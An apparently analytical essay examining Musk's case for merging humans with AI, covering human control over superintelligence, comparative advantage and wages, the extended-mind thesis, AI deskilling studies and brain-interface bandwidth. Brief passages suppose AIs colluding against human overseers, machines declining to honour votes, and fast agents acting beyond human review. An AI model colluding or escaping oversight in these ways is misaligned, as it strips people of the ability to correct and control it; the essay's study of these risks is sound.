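Chimpanzees, however, never had any say in whether they would end up in charge of humans, while people still control the engineering and law that partly determine whether a superintelligence does what they want. If the engineering works, an AI could be vastly more able than its owners and still do as they ask. Anyone who says that people will be like chimpanzees is assuming that the engineering will fail, which is what they need to show.

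Musk acts as though ownership will continue to matter. He told The Economist that AI will eventually control almost everything (*Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*). Yet he keeps more than 80% of the voting shares in SpaceX, which now develops AI as well as rockets, to make sure it sticks to its plan for a colony on Mars.

### When the less able are in charge

In ordinary life, influence often doesn't depend on ability. A pensioner who can't read a balance sheet can fire her accountant. A patient who knows no anatomy decides whether the surgeon may operate. Most voters know far less about tax law than the officials who write it, but every few years they can vote out the politicians those officials work for.

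AI systems already outdo most of their users at many tasks, and so far the users still give the instructions. In December 2026, the best AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In October, OpenAI published an AI-generated method of multiplying large numbers (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). It very slightly beat what experts had widely believed to be the best possible speed, according to David Harvey's note on the algorithm (October 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) reported that a team of ten bots statistically tied with a team of ten professional forecasters on questions from May to August 2026. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from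 under 1% in February.

But such arrangements depend on incentives and checks. The accountant wants his fee, and he knows that his client can sue him, report him to the body that licenses him, or ask another accountant to check the books. She can also tell, sooner or later, whether the tax office is satisfied.

Some of this might carry over to superintelligence. People could get a second opinion from a rival AI, as long as the two AIs didn't collude and at least one of them was honest. Musk proposed something similar in July 2026. The Economist reported that he wanted the leading AI companies, including Chinese ones, to have a week or two to inspect each other's new models before release, so that competitors could "keep each other honest." Clients could also still judge results that come quickly, such as whether a patient's pain has stopped.

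The rest looks weaker, because an AI has no career to lose unless its designers give it something that works like one, and nobody could judge a fifty-year plan for the world economy by waiting to see how it turned out. The client would have to trust either the plan or another machine's opinion of it.

Voters have a similar problem. A defeated president leaves office because soldiers, judges and clerks stop taking orders from him, and because a government that defied the result would face a country of people who could refuse to work or pay taxes. Officials also have to live under the laws they write. If machines did the enforcement and the work, a vote would have force only if the machines complied with the result. Designers might manage to build machines that do, perhaps even more reliably than people, but democracies have not had to depend on that before.

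The Obsolescence premise is therefore more plausible than the comparison with cats makes it look, but only under certain conditions. Unaugmented people would lose their influence if the machines had goals that conflicted with theirs and the freedom to pursue them, or if people let their existing sources of leverage weaken without replacing them. A gap in intelligence makes both more dangerous but doesn't cause either by itself. Some people would try to prevent the gap by limiting what AI can do.

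### What comparative advantage can promise

Economists have a well-known reason to doubt that people will become unnecessary. The principle of comparative advantage, which goes back to David Ricardo, holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as they differ in how much of one good they must give up to make another. Herbert Simon, another founder of AI research, applied the principle to machines in 1960, as Muehlhauser recounts. He thought machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years, but that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work and face-to-face services.

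Suppose there are only two goods, computer programs and food. In an hour, an AI system with a robot body can write 100 programs or grow enough food for 20 meals. A person can write one program or grow enough food for two meals.

| | Programs per hour | Meals per hour | What one meal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 20 | 5 programs |
| Person | 1 | 2 | Half a program |

The AI is better at both farming and programming. But in the time it takes to grow a meal, it could write five programs, while the person could write only half a program in the time they take to grow one. Say they agree to trade at two programs per meal. The person farms for an hour, eats one meal and trades the other for two programs. Producing all of that alone would have taken two and a half hours. The AI's owner gets a meal for two programs instead of five. Both sides would still gain if the AI were a thousand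 times faster at both jobs, because it would still give up five programs for every meal it grew, so there is work for the person however clever the AI becomes.

This reply becomes weaker as AI systems multiply. Once there are enough of them to grow food as well as write programs, the price of a meal settles at five programs, because an AI could write five programs in the time it takes to grow one meal. The person's hour of farming now buys ten programs. That is a tenth of what an AI system's hour is worth, and it can't rise further, because an employer could replace an hour of the person's work with six minutes of AI time. If a billion people work alongside a billion AI systems, the people earn about 9% of all income. If they work alongside a trillion, they earn about 0.01%, even though their hourly pay is the same.

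Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives much the same result in a general model with many kinds of work. He assumes that computers can eventually do every job and that computing power keeps growing without limit. Wages then settle at or below the cost of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work. They stay above zero and are higher on average than before, but labour's share of national income falls towards zero. In his model, the economy automates all the essential work, because any left to people could never grow and would hold back everything else. People do at most some of the rest, rather than dividing the jobs with machines as a textbook example might suggest.

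This could take a long time. Restrepo estimates that today's computers can perform about 10^21 operations per second in total, and one human brain between 10^16 and 10^18. If replacing a worker takes as much computing power as a brain has, eight billion people are equivalent to at least 80,000 times the capacity of all those computers. Computing power would have to double about 16 times before the ceiling on labour's share fell to half. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing power could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second, which would make the human contribution negligible.

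*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) questions the assumption that all jobs are equally easy to automate. Seeing, walking and handling objects come easily to people but can take far more computing than mathematics does. If automating some essential physical work stays expensive enough, people could go on doing it for a long time and keep a real share of income. They could keep that share forever only if computing power stopped growing or no amount of it could do the work. This would also be an odd form of human control, since machines would do the thinking.

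Even steady wages are not certain, because farming takes land as well as labour. If the person in the example rents a field that AI companies want for a data centre, the farmer has to leave once they offer more than the whole harvest is worth. The farmer could write programs instead, but one program buys a fifth of a meal at the old price, and less now that land is scarce. A twelve-hour day would bring in 2.4 meals at best. The farmer goes hungry even though Ricardo's principle still holds, since trading still leaves the farmer better off than not trading.

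Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes this argument about land and other things in fixed supply. It estimates a one-in-three chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what people need to survive, and a two-in-three chance that they will within 100. These odds are guesses rather than the output of a model. It also predicts that technological progress will hold wages up for a time. *On comparative advantage and AGI* offers the horse as a precedent. People still keep horses, mostly for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car, and no law of economics guaranteed horses jobs or a minimum wage.

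*AGI will not make labor worthless* defends the optimistic view. One reader objected that if robots cost a twentieth as much as people, any company that refused to use them would go out of business. An economist could correctly answer that people would still find jobs by working for a twentieth of the pay, but that prospect is not reassuring.

Low wages need not mean poverty. Epoch AI points out that people could live on dividends, government benefits or charity, and that a farmer who owned the field instead of renting it would be rich. Musk expects a "universal high income." But employers pay wages because they need the work, and whoever pays a benefit has no such need and could stop. Dividends are safer, as long as the courts protect shareholders who contribute only capital. In both cases, people's income would depend on their political and legal power, so it can't also be the source of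 that power.

Comparative advantage does not give people the missing power, because it is a theory about gains from trade. It can even be used to measure how little bargaining power people would have left. In the example with a trillion AI systems, output would fall by about 0.01% if all one billion workers went on strike.

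## Are people already cyborgs?

The Obsolescence premise is about unaugmented people, but by Musk's account almost everyone is already augmented. In his 2017 interviews for Wait But Why, he said that people don't appreciate that "they are already a cyborg." He said that one person with a spreadsheet could outdo an Empire State Building full of people with calculators, and that leaving a phone behind feels like losing a limb. The next year he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that a phone is an extension of its owner, but that information passes between the two through a "tiny straw" that should be a "giant river," as quoted in HotHardware's *Musk Says To Control AI Humans Need To Merge With It*.

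This claim makes merging sound less drastic. If people have already merged with their phones, a brain implant would only improve the connection. The claim also seems to support Sharing, since phone owners already treat the machine's memory and arithmetic as their own. And it puts the burden on anyone who refuses an implant to explain why implanting a chip is worse than carrying one.

Altman also counted phones and feeds as the start of the merge, but he thought they steer their users. He wrote that search engines "decide what we think." In a footnote, he compared the capture of people's attention to a sugar epidemic. He said that he could still remember having an attention span, and that he was angry and unhappy more often than before.

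Musk describes people as controlling their phones, while Altman describes them as being controlled by their phones. Some of Musk's evidence fits Altman's description just as well. People who miss a phone like a limb may have made it part of themselves, or they may miss it the way a smoker misses cigarettes.

### Otto's notebook

Before smartphones existed, philosophers were already arguing about whether tools can be part of a mind. The standard case in favour comes from *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which begins with the video game Tetris. A player who wants to know whether a falling block will fit a gap can rotate it mentally, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about a third of a second. If a brain implant rotated the block as fast as the button does, most people would count that as thinking. Clark and Chalmers ask why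 rotating it with the button shouldn't count too, when the only obvious difference is that it happens outside the head. Their conclusion, known as the parity principle, is that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it also counts as thinking outside it.

Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes down whatever he learns. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls the address and walks there too. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed this before he looked it up, because his notebook explains his walk just as Inga's memory explains hers.

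Not every notebook qualifies. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's:

- Constancy: he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- Access: he can get the information without difficulty.
- Trust: he accepts what he reads automatically.
- Past endorsement: the information is there because he once consciously accepted it.

Clark and Chalmers regard the first three conditions as crucial and past endorsement as debatable, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. They thought the Internet would probably fail several of the conditions unless its user was "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting." Such users were rare in 1998 and are common now, so Musk's claim has become more plausible under these conditions.

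Clark took the idea further in his book *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), where he argued that people are cyborgs by nature because their brains readily make outside tools part of how they think. He applied this to chatbots in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*. Because he sees combining brains with tools as basic to human nature, he resists the fear that AI must weaken the mind, but he also wants people to get better at judging what to trust.

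If Clark is right that people are already cyborgs, then so is Musk, but this does little to support his case for merging with AI. A scribe with a clay tablet would also be a cyborg, and the tablet wouldn't preserve the scribe's influence beside a superintelligence. Musk still has to show that a superintelligent implant would help its owner keep that influence in a way the tablet can't.

### Connected to a mind or part of one

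In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008), the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a mind with being part of one. A mathematician who works with a pencil would calculate worse without it, but nobody concludes that the pencil is thinking. On their view, Otto uses the notebook, but his mind does not extend beyond his skull. They add that marks on paper, unlike thoughts, have meaning only because people give it to them.

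Their position is close to what philosophers call embedded cognition. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, supporters of embedded cognition disagree with Clark and Chalmers about whether anything in a person's surroundings can literally be part of that person's mind.

Clark replies that he never took connection to be enough. A neuron can't think by itself any more than a pencil can. He judges a part by the job it does in the whole system, and the connection only makes the notebook available to serve as a memory. This answers the objection about the pencil, but it won't persuade someone who thinks memory is a particular kind of process in the brain and not simply whatever does memory's job.

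The argument about control doesn't depend much on who wins this dispute, since Otto's notebook gets him to the museum whether or not it is part of his mind. But the stronger the case that an AI system thinks, the more it looks like a second mind working alongside its user's. Clark and Chalmers suggest that even another person, such as a spouse, a secretary or an accountant, might hold part of someone's beliefs. That wouldn't guarantee control, because an accountant who holds some of a client's beliefs about her money can still steal it.

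### Four ways to plan a Saturday

Suppose a woman with a healthy memory is planning a Saturday in New York. Her notebook contains the address of a museum she likes. A search engine gives her the address of any museum she names. A recommendation feed shows her a clip of an exhibition she has never heard of, and she decides to go. Or she tells an AI agent to plan a nice day, and it picks the exhibition, buys the ticket and tells her when to leave.

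| | Notebook | Search engine | Feed | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constancy | Yes | Usually | She opens it often, but rarely to settle a question | For the tasks she hands over |
| Access | Yes | Yes | Poor; she can't call up what she needs | Yes |
| Trust | Yes | Usually, for an address | Often, without noticing | Often, especially after a few good Saturdays |
| Past endorsement | Yes, she wrote it | No | No | Only of her own instructions |
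| Whose goals? | Hers | Hers and the advertisers' | Largely the company's | Hers, as the system interprets them and the company permits |

The search engine does well on the three crucial conditions, at least for addresses. The feed is a bad memory because she can't retrieve a fact from it when she needs one, yet it may still supply many of her beliefs. The agent is harder to classify because it gives her a decision, whereas the notebook gave her a fact. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined the word "midtended" for cases like this, which fall between what a person intends and what an outside tool adds. She may approve of the plan and even feel it is just what she wanted, although she would never have come up with it.

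The last row of the table isn't one of Clark and Chalmers's conditions. They didn't need it, because a notebook has no goals and only Otto writes in his. They did ask whether Otto would believe something another person had slipped into the notebook, but declined to give a general answer. That question is central for a feed, because a company decides what goes into it every time the user opens it.

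Otto's habit of accepting whatever he reads helps make the notebook part of his mind, but it would also let anyone who changed the address send him to 51st Street. A device can therefore become easier to use against someone as it comes closer to being part of their mind. This risk matters more because experiments have found that AI systems can shift their users' opinions. Clark and Chalmers wrote that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. Someone who takes the extended mind literally has a good reason to want strict laws about who may alter a feed.

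### What happens when the tool goes away

Clark and Chalmers wrote that removing the external part of an extended mind would make a person less competent, just as removing part of the brain would. Researchers have been testing versions of this claim for about fifteen years.

The early work was about search engines. A 2011 paper in *Science* reported that people who expected to be able to look something up later remembered less of it, but remembered better where to find it. It also reported that hard questions made people think of computers, which slowed them in naming the colour of computer-related words. A large replication project failed to reproduce the colour result in 2018, and *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* (2020) reports another unsuccessful attempt. The memory result looks better supported. *Is AI making us stupid?*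 (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) cites considerable evidence that people recall less of what they can store on a computer, at least partly because they put less effort into learning it.

A chatbot can take over reasoning as well as remembering. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems to solve. About half the people had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which was removed without warning for the last three problems. The first experiment may have kept too many weak participants in the AI group, so they ran a second with a pretest and analysed 585 people. In that experiment, those who had used the AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who never had it. In a smaller reading comprehension experiment, the figures were 76% and 89%.

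The drop on fractions was concentrated among the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is weaker than the main one, although the groups had done about equally well on the pretest. Nobody's pay depended on correct answers, and the test came immediately after the AI was removed, so irritation may have caused part of the drop.

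*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarises a 2025 trial in which Bastani and colleagues assigned about 1,000 high-school students to work with or without AI, rather than letting them choose. Students whose AI would give them answers did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Students whose AI gave hints did 127% better in practice, with no detectable loss on the exam.

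*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that an ordinary chatbot can even help people learn. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, and about half were allowed to use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who scored 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. The gains faded among students who had made the AI write for them, but they were only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people.

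Differences in working time may explain some of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups equal time, but outside a laboratory people often use AI to finish sooner. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 55 programming students working with or without AI. Of those without AI, 85% could accurately recall a line of the code they had just submitted, against 48% of those with it. Two days later, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, against 4% of the others. But on one of the tasks, the students without AI had worked nearly twice as long. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled ten studies of programming education and found no reliable effect on learning.

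The evidence from everyday use is less conclusive but covers a longer period. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines an online mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer fell by 25% on problems that AI solves easily, relative to problems that it doesn't. A student who would have had a 70% chance of solving such a problem would now have about a 64% chance. The true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%, and students were not assigned to use AI at random, so something else may have contributed.

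People who already have a skill matter more to the argument for merging than students who are still learning it, because they could check a machine's work. In a Polish study, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using an AI detector. After they began using it, they found adenomas in only 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats this drop as a warning that needs more research, because other changes in a clinic can affect a before-and-after comparison.

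A Norwegian trial did not find the same drop. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI polyp detector. The less experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of patients before the AI was introduced, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. After adjustment for differences between patients, the trial found that these doctors had neither gained nor lost skill. The experienced doctors hardly changed at any stage. For both groups, a drop in the odds of detection as large as the Polish one would fall just outside the trial's margin of error. But the trial included only 13 doctors, and the two studies counted different growths.

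These studies suggest that people who hand a whole task to AI tend to become worse at it, or never learn it, while people who use AI to understand the task often don't. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) found a similar split among 10,419 competitive programmers. According to Fan, heavy reliance on AI went with smaller gains in skill only among those who used it in place of practice. Cash and colleagues add that basic abilities such as working memory may be safer than skills, since even deliberate training barely changes them. Most of the experiments are short, though, and Fan concludes that they don't justify any claim about whole populations.

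A believer in the extended mind could object that these tests are unfair because they remove part of a person's mind and grade the rest. But the comparison groups also had no AI during the tests, and in several studies they did better. The people who had relied on AI had lost, or never developed, some ability of their own. This matters for control because someone has to notice when the AI is wrong. A patient doesn't need to recognise a polyp as long as her doctor can. If the doctor can't do it without an AI detector, neither of them will know what the detector has missed.

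### What phones show about merging

The already-cyborgs claim gives some support to the argument for merging. Without surgery, people can build an outside device into their thinking so thoroughly that they stop noticing it. That makes Sharing easier to believe, at least for memory and arithmetic.

The claim that people are already cyborgs does much less to show that a faster connection is all that's missing. Clark and Chalmers imagine a woman called Lucy, whose memory has only a slow link to the rest of her brain. They say she still believes whatever she can retrieve without much trouble, so on their account speed doesn't decide what is part of a mind. Musk's own history of the phone also suggests that people grew closer to their machines without faster output. The two-thumb typing he complained about to Urban replaced typing with ten fingers and made people's output slower, yet over the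 same years they became so attached to their devices that he calls them cyborgs.

Musk could answer that a phone is only a weak merger and that speed will matter more when the device is an AI. But that makes the comparison much less reassuring. Urban himself wondered in Wait But Why whether something smarter than any human would be content to serve as an extension of one, a question that doesn't arise with a tool like a spreadsheet.

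Altman's version counts against the argument more directly. If the merge has begun, and its effect so far is that phones tell people what to do, then Steering is already failing with systems far less capable than a superintelligence. He exaggerates, since people do ignore their phones, and the problem may come less from the connection than from companies designing feeds to hold attention because they sell advertising. A device that answered only to its owner might behave much better, but the improvement would come from its loyalty, which an AI could have without being merged with anyone.

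## Would a faster link let people share an AI's abilities?

In a February 2017 speech in Dubai, Musk said that computers communicate at "a trillion bits per second" while people typing on a phone manage about 10, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk says humans need to merge with machines*. That gap seems to leave enormous room for a faster link, but such a link will help people use an AI's abilities as their own only if speed is what stops them now.

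### Ten bits and a trillion

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If all 26 letters of the alphabet were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits. English is far more predictable than that, so people can often finish each other's sentences. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that a character of English carries about 1 bit to a reader who knows the preceding text. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives a range of 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter.

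Someone who types 40 words a minute hits about 4 keys a second, counting spaces, which comes to roughly 4 to 6 bits a second. Musk's figure of 10 is too high for most typists, but it is the right order of magnitude. It does fit an expert, since Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculate 10 bits a second for someone typing 120 words a minute.

The trillion is harder to defend because it measures something different, the raw capacity of a machine, and most of those bits would make no difference to anything a person wanted to know. People also have a high raw capacity. Zheng and Meister calculate that the 6 million cone cells in one eye can pass on about 1.6 billion bits a second. Machines are much slower when measured the way Musk measured thumbs. An AI that wrote 100 words of English a second would produce about 600 bits a second, which is 150 times as fast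 as the ordinary typist but nowhere near a hundred billion times.

People can already close some of the gap by talking. At 160 words a minute, the recommended pace for a presentation, a speaker produces about 13 bits a second, more than three times an ordinary typist's rate. Implants have mostly been slower than speech. Zheng and Meister cite one that turned intended handwriting into text at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second, and another that decoded intended speech at up to 62 words a minute. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found that the BCI carried between 0.3 and 0.5 bits a second in pointing tasks, while an ordinary mouse carried about 5 or 6. These devices can change the life of someone who can't speak or hold a mouse, but for everyone else they would currently be slower than speaking or using a mouse.

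### What a faster link would save

Suppose a manager types a 50-word instruction to an AI agent, which then works on it all day. At 40 words a minute, the typing takes her 75 seconds. In the evening she spends two hours working out what the agent did and whether it is any good. A link a thousand times faster would cut the typing to less than a tenth of a second, saving about 1% of the time she spends on the job. An infinitely fast link would also save about 1%, because speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took.

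A faster link does more for people who work with an AI in short exchanges. An architect who sends 200 ten-word messages in a day spends 50 minutes typing them, and a good implant might save nearly all of that time. But dictation would already cut it to 12.5 minutes, so brain surgery would have to be worth saving at most another 12.5 minutes a day.

Buterin hopes a BCI will cut each exchange from seconds to milliseconds, which would help with this kind of work more than the extra bandwidth Musk argues for. A lorry full of hard drives can move more data per hour than most internet connections, but each delivery takes too long for a conversation. Buterin also expects a BCI to reduce the mental effort of asking a computer for facts or suggestions.

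The machine's half of an exchange can take milliseconds, but the human half limits its speed. At 10 bits a second, a single yes-or-no decision takes at least a tenth of a second, and it may well take longer. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain people were about what they would see and how long they had to see it, then used people's accuracy to estimate how fast they could process the information. They estimated about 3 to 4 bits a second, at which rate a yes-or-no decision takes a quarter to a third of a second.

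In one millisecond, a person can contribute at most about a hundredth of a bit. Buterin hoped that human feedback at every step would make an AI safer. If the steps are a millisecond apart, either the AI waits for the person and loses its speed, or it continues without them and the person reviews a small fraction of what it does. Armed forces face the same choice with fast weapons. Cutting an exchange from five seconds to half a second would still be pleasant and useful, but it wouldn't let a person keep pace with a machine that thinks a thousand times faster.

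### Getting meaning into a brain

The manager's two hours of checking would shrink if a link could put the agent's results straight into her head. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that this is much harder than it sounds, because the difficulty lies in making sense of data rather than receiving it quickly. The eyes already send the brain a huge amount of data, and the brain uses a great deal of machinery to interpret it. More data would do little to speed up thinking or learning unless engineers also upgraded that machinery, which includes almost all of the brain. People would need a prosthesis for the whole brain, and that would be an artificial general intelligence. Anyone who had built one could use it outside the body, without surgery.

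Bostrom also doubted that people could download knowledge from one another. Two computers can open the same file because they use the same format. Brains have no common format, and the meaning of a memory is probably spread across the activity of many neurons, in a pattern that differs from person to person. This obstacle might not be permanent. Software already learns the firing patterns of each patient who uses an implant to move a cursor, and better software might learn how a particular brain represents more complicated things.

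Skills look harder to transfer than facts. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, considers copying a pattern of activity from a pianist's cortex into another person's. The pattern would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles, senses and past experience, and correct that person's characteristic errors. Stimulating the brain may help people learn faster, but on this account they would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts and abstract ideas directly.

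The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam described to Wait But Why four levels at which a brain link might deliver knowledge. At the first, a person wants a fact and the text appears in the mind's eye, like using a search engine without a screen. At the second, the fact arrives a moment later, as if from memory, and at the third it arrives so smoothly that the person can't tell it came from outside. The fourth is understanding, such as downloading *Moby Dick* and immediately having opinions about its themes. Naam thought all four were possible but that the last would take a very long time, "if ever." Sharing an AI's abilities would require something like the fourth level, because a manager who only knew every fact in her AI agent's report would still have to think about whether its plan was wise.

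### Is thought itself slow?

Bostrom's argument is mostly about input, whereas Musk told his Dubai audience that the trouble was "particularly output," as Fortune reported. Output seems like the right place to look for a bottleneck, because people can take in a whole scene at a glance but can only describe it one word at a time. If people think faster than they can speak or type, a device that reads the brain could let them communicate faster.

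Zheng and Meister deny that they pile up. They surveyed measurements made over most of a century and worked out how many different outcomes a person could choose among in a given time. They ignored differences that don't affect the outcome, such as how hard a typist strikes a key. Almost all the rates were within a small factor of 10 bits a second.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
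| Playing Tetris at a high level | 7 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Professional play at the video game StarCraft | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, measured across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

Blindfolded Rubik's cube solving is the most telling case because it separates thinking from moving. A competitor studies the scrambled cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so memorizing one means taking in about 65 bits, which a recent record holder did in about five and a half seconds. Competitors tend to spend about as long looking at the cube as turning it. If their minds were fast and their hands were the limit, looking should take far less time than turning.

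Zheng and Meister suggest that inner life feels much richer than speech because people could think any one of about a thousand different things in the next second, and so feel as if they could think them all at once. They call this "the Musk illusion" and predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, so he might as well use a telephone. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist not involved in the work, said that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get around the limit.

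The figure of 10 is rough, because several rates in the table are three to five times higher and the figure covers only tasks with a definite right answer. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Jiang points out that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans or ideas remains possible. The cube and card examples make a very fast stream unlikely for anything people have to take in and use, but they don't rule it out for ideas that stay in the head.

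Still, suppose the true limit is 50 bits a second. A perfect link would then make the ordinary typist about twelve times faster, and someone who already dictates about four times faster. Musk told Urban that he wanted to raise bandwidth "by orders of magnitude," meaning by tens or hundreds of times or more. Engineers could build a link with that much capacity, but a person couldn't use most of it.

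Matt Angle, an executive at Paradromics, which develops high-data-rate brain implants, accepts most of this. He replied to Zheng and Meister in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. If human behaviour runs below 100 bits a second, he wrote, an interface with complete access to someone's brain could send everything that person wanted to do through a telephone modem from 1959.

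Angle nevertheless has two good reasons for wanting implants with many electrodes. One is that a device may have to record a lot of neural activity to find a simple intention in it, just as a speed camera needs a detailed photograph to read the few characters on a number plate. The other is that people value the experience of moving and seeing, and nobody wants to give it up just because a robot and a narrator could get the same tasks done. Describing even a crude version of a person's posture, with 14 groups of joints in 10 possible positions each, takes about 465 bits a second. Angle imagines a fairground game in which the player looks at pictures and throws a basketball into one hoop for a cat and another for a dog. Each picture requires only a one-bit decision, but someone who just said "left" to a robot would miss the fun. This is a strong case for giving paralysed people rich control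 of their limbs, but it doesn't suggest that such control would help anyone keep up with a superintelligence.

A slow channel can also be powerful. An owner who writes "sell the house" sends 14 characters, or roughly 14 bits, but lawyers, banks and removal firms may then work for months to carry out the instruction. Jiang observes that a short sentence can convey a great deal between people who share a language, a history and a situation. Likewise, the better an AI can predict what its user wants, the less she should have to tell it, so the Bandwidth premise may get weaker as AI improves.

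### Sending what people don't say

Musk's best reply is that bits of text are the wrong measure. He told Urban that he could picture a bouquet of flowers clearly but would need a lot of words to convey even an approximation of it. Wait But Why treats words as a lossy compression of thought, like a photograph shrunk to a small file by discarding some of the detail. Musk imagined "consensual telepathy," in which people would exchange concepts directly. If that worked, a link might carry things that nobody would type, however fast they could type.

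The most detailed hopeful account comes from Naomi Bashkansky, who resigned from OpenAI in July 2026 and joined Conduit, a start-up that trains AI models to turn brain signals into text without surgery. In *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026), she imagines putting on a headband in 2027 and looking over her AI agent's work. She is confused by the labels on a plot, annoyed by the agent's prose and curious about some symbols, but she doesn't put any of this into words. Every ten seconds, Conduit's model turns her vague reactions into clear requests and sends them to the agent, which relabels the plot, rewrites the paragraph and explains the equations.

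By 2030, in her account, AI companies train their models to accept the encoded brain signals directly, so she can send mental images. Conduit also begins work on devices that write to the brain. By 2035, when she wonders about a problem, she gets flashes of intuition from the web. Her AI feels like "a sixth sense and another limb," and she thinks faster than ever even when the AI is off.

The 2027 scene is the strongest part of Bashkansky's case because it doesn't require anyone to think faster. The device saves her the effort of noticing a reaction, deciding that it matters and finding words for it, which is close to what Buterin meant by mental effort. It also doesn't need a perfect signal. She compares it to satellite navigation in a city, where a poor signal becomes useful once software combines it with a map and a route. She reports that the similarity between what Conduit's model predicts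 and what people actually wrote rises linearly with the logarithm of the hours of data. That is encouraging, but if going from 1,000 hours to 10,000 brings a certain gain, the next gain of that size takes 90,000 more hours.

A deeper problem, according to Jiang, is that a device that records more of the brain also picks up more that its owner doesn't mean. The language system may activate a word as only one of several candidates. A person may prepare an action and then call it off, or have a feeling they wouldn't endorse. None of this counts as something the person has said until they recognise and confirm it, and they can confirm it only at human speed. Jiang therefore expects better decoding to bring real gains early on, then much smaller ones as confirmation becomes the bottleneck.

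Bashkansky's morning avoids the bottleneck because she has switched on automatic sending. While she makes coffee, she briefly thinks about lunch with a job candidate the next day, and the agent decides to update a plot she might want to show. This is delightful if the agent guesses well, but she hasn't asked for the plot, and the more often the agent acts on her passing thoughts, the more it decides for her. Musk promised Urban that thoughts would stay private because "you would have to will it" for anyone to receive them, but that safeguard would limit the link to the speed at which people can will messages.

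### Widening thought itself

In June 2026, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon asked what a slow brain would do amid fast machinery. That is a fair question for anyone who proposes only a faster link. A more ambitious proposal is to change the brain as well, by adding new brain-like tissue or software that does part of the thinking. This would address Bostrom's objection that faster input is of little use unless the brain's ability to process it also improves. Scientific American quotes Meister as saying that a person who could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits a second, would go some way towards closing the gap between the senses and the mind.

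Nobody knows why people can't already follow several trains of thought at once. A shortage of neurons doesn't obviously explain it. Zheng and Meister cite a realistic simulation of simple decision-making that needed only 2,000 neurons, and they calculate that the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons to control 5,000 fruit flies. Even so, chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. One theory is that brains evolved to steer a body, which can go in only one direction at once. If the limit comes from how the brain is organised, it might also apply to any extra tissue grafted on.

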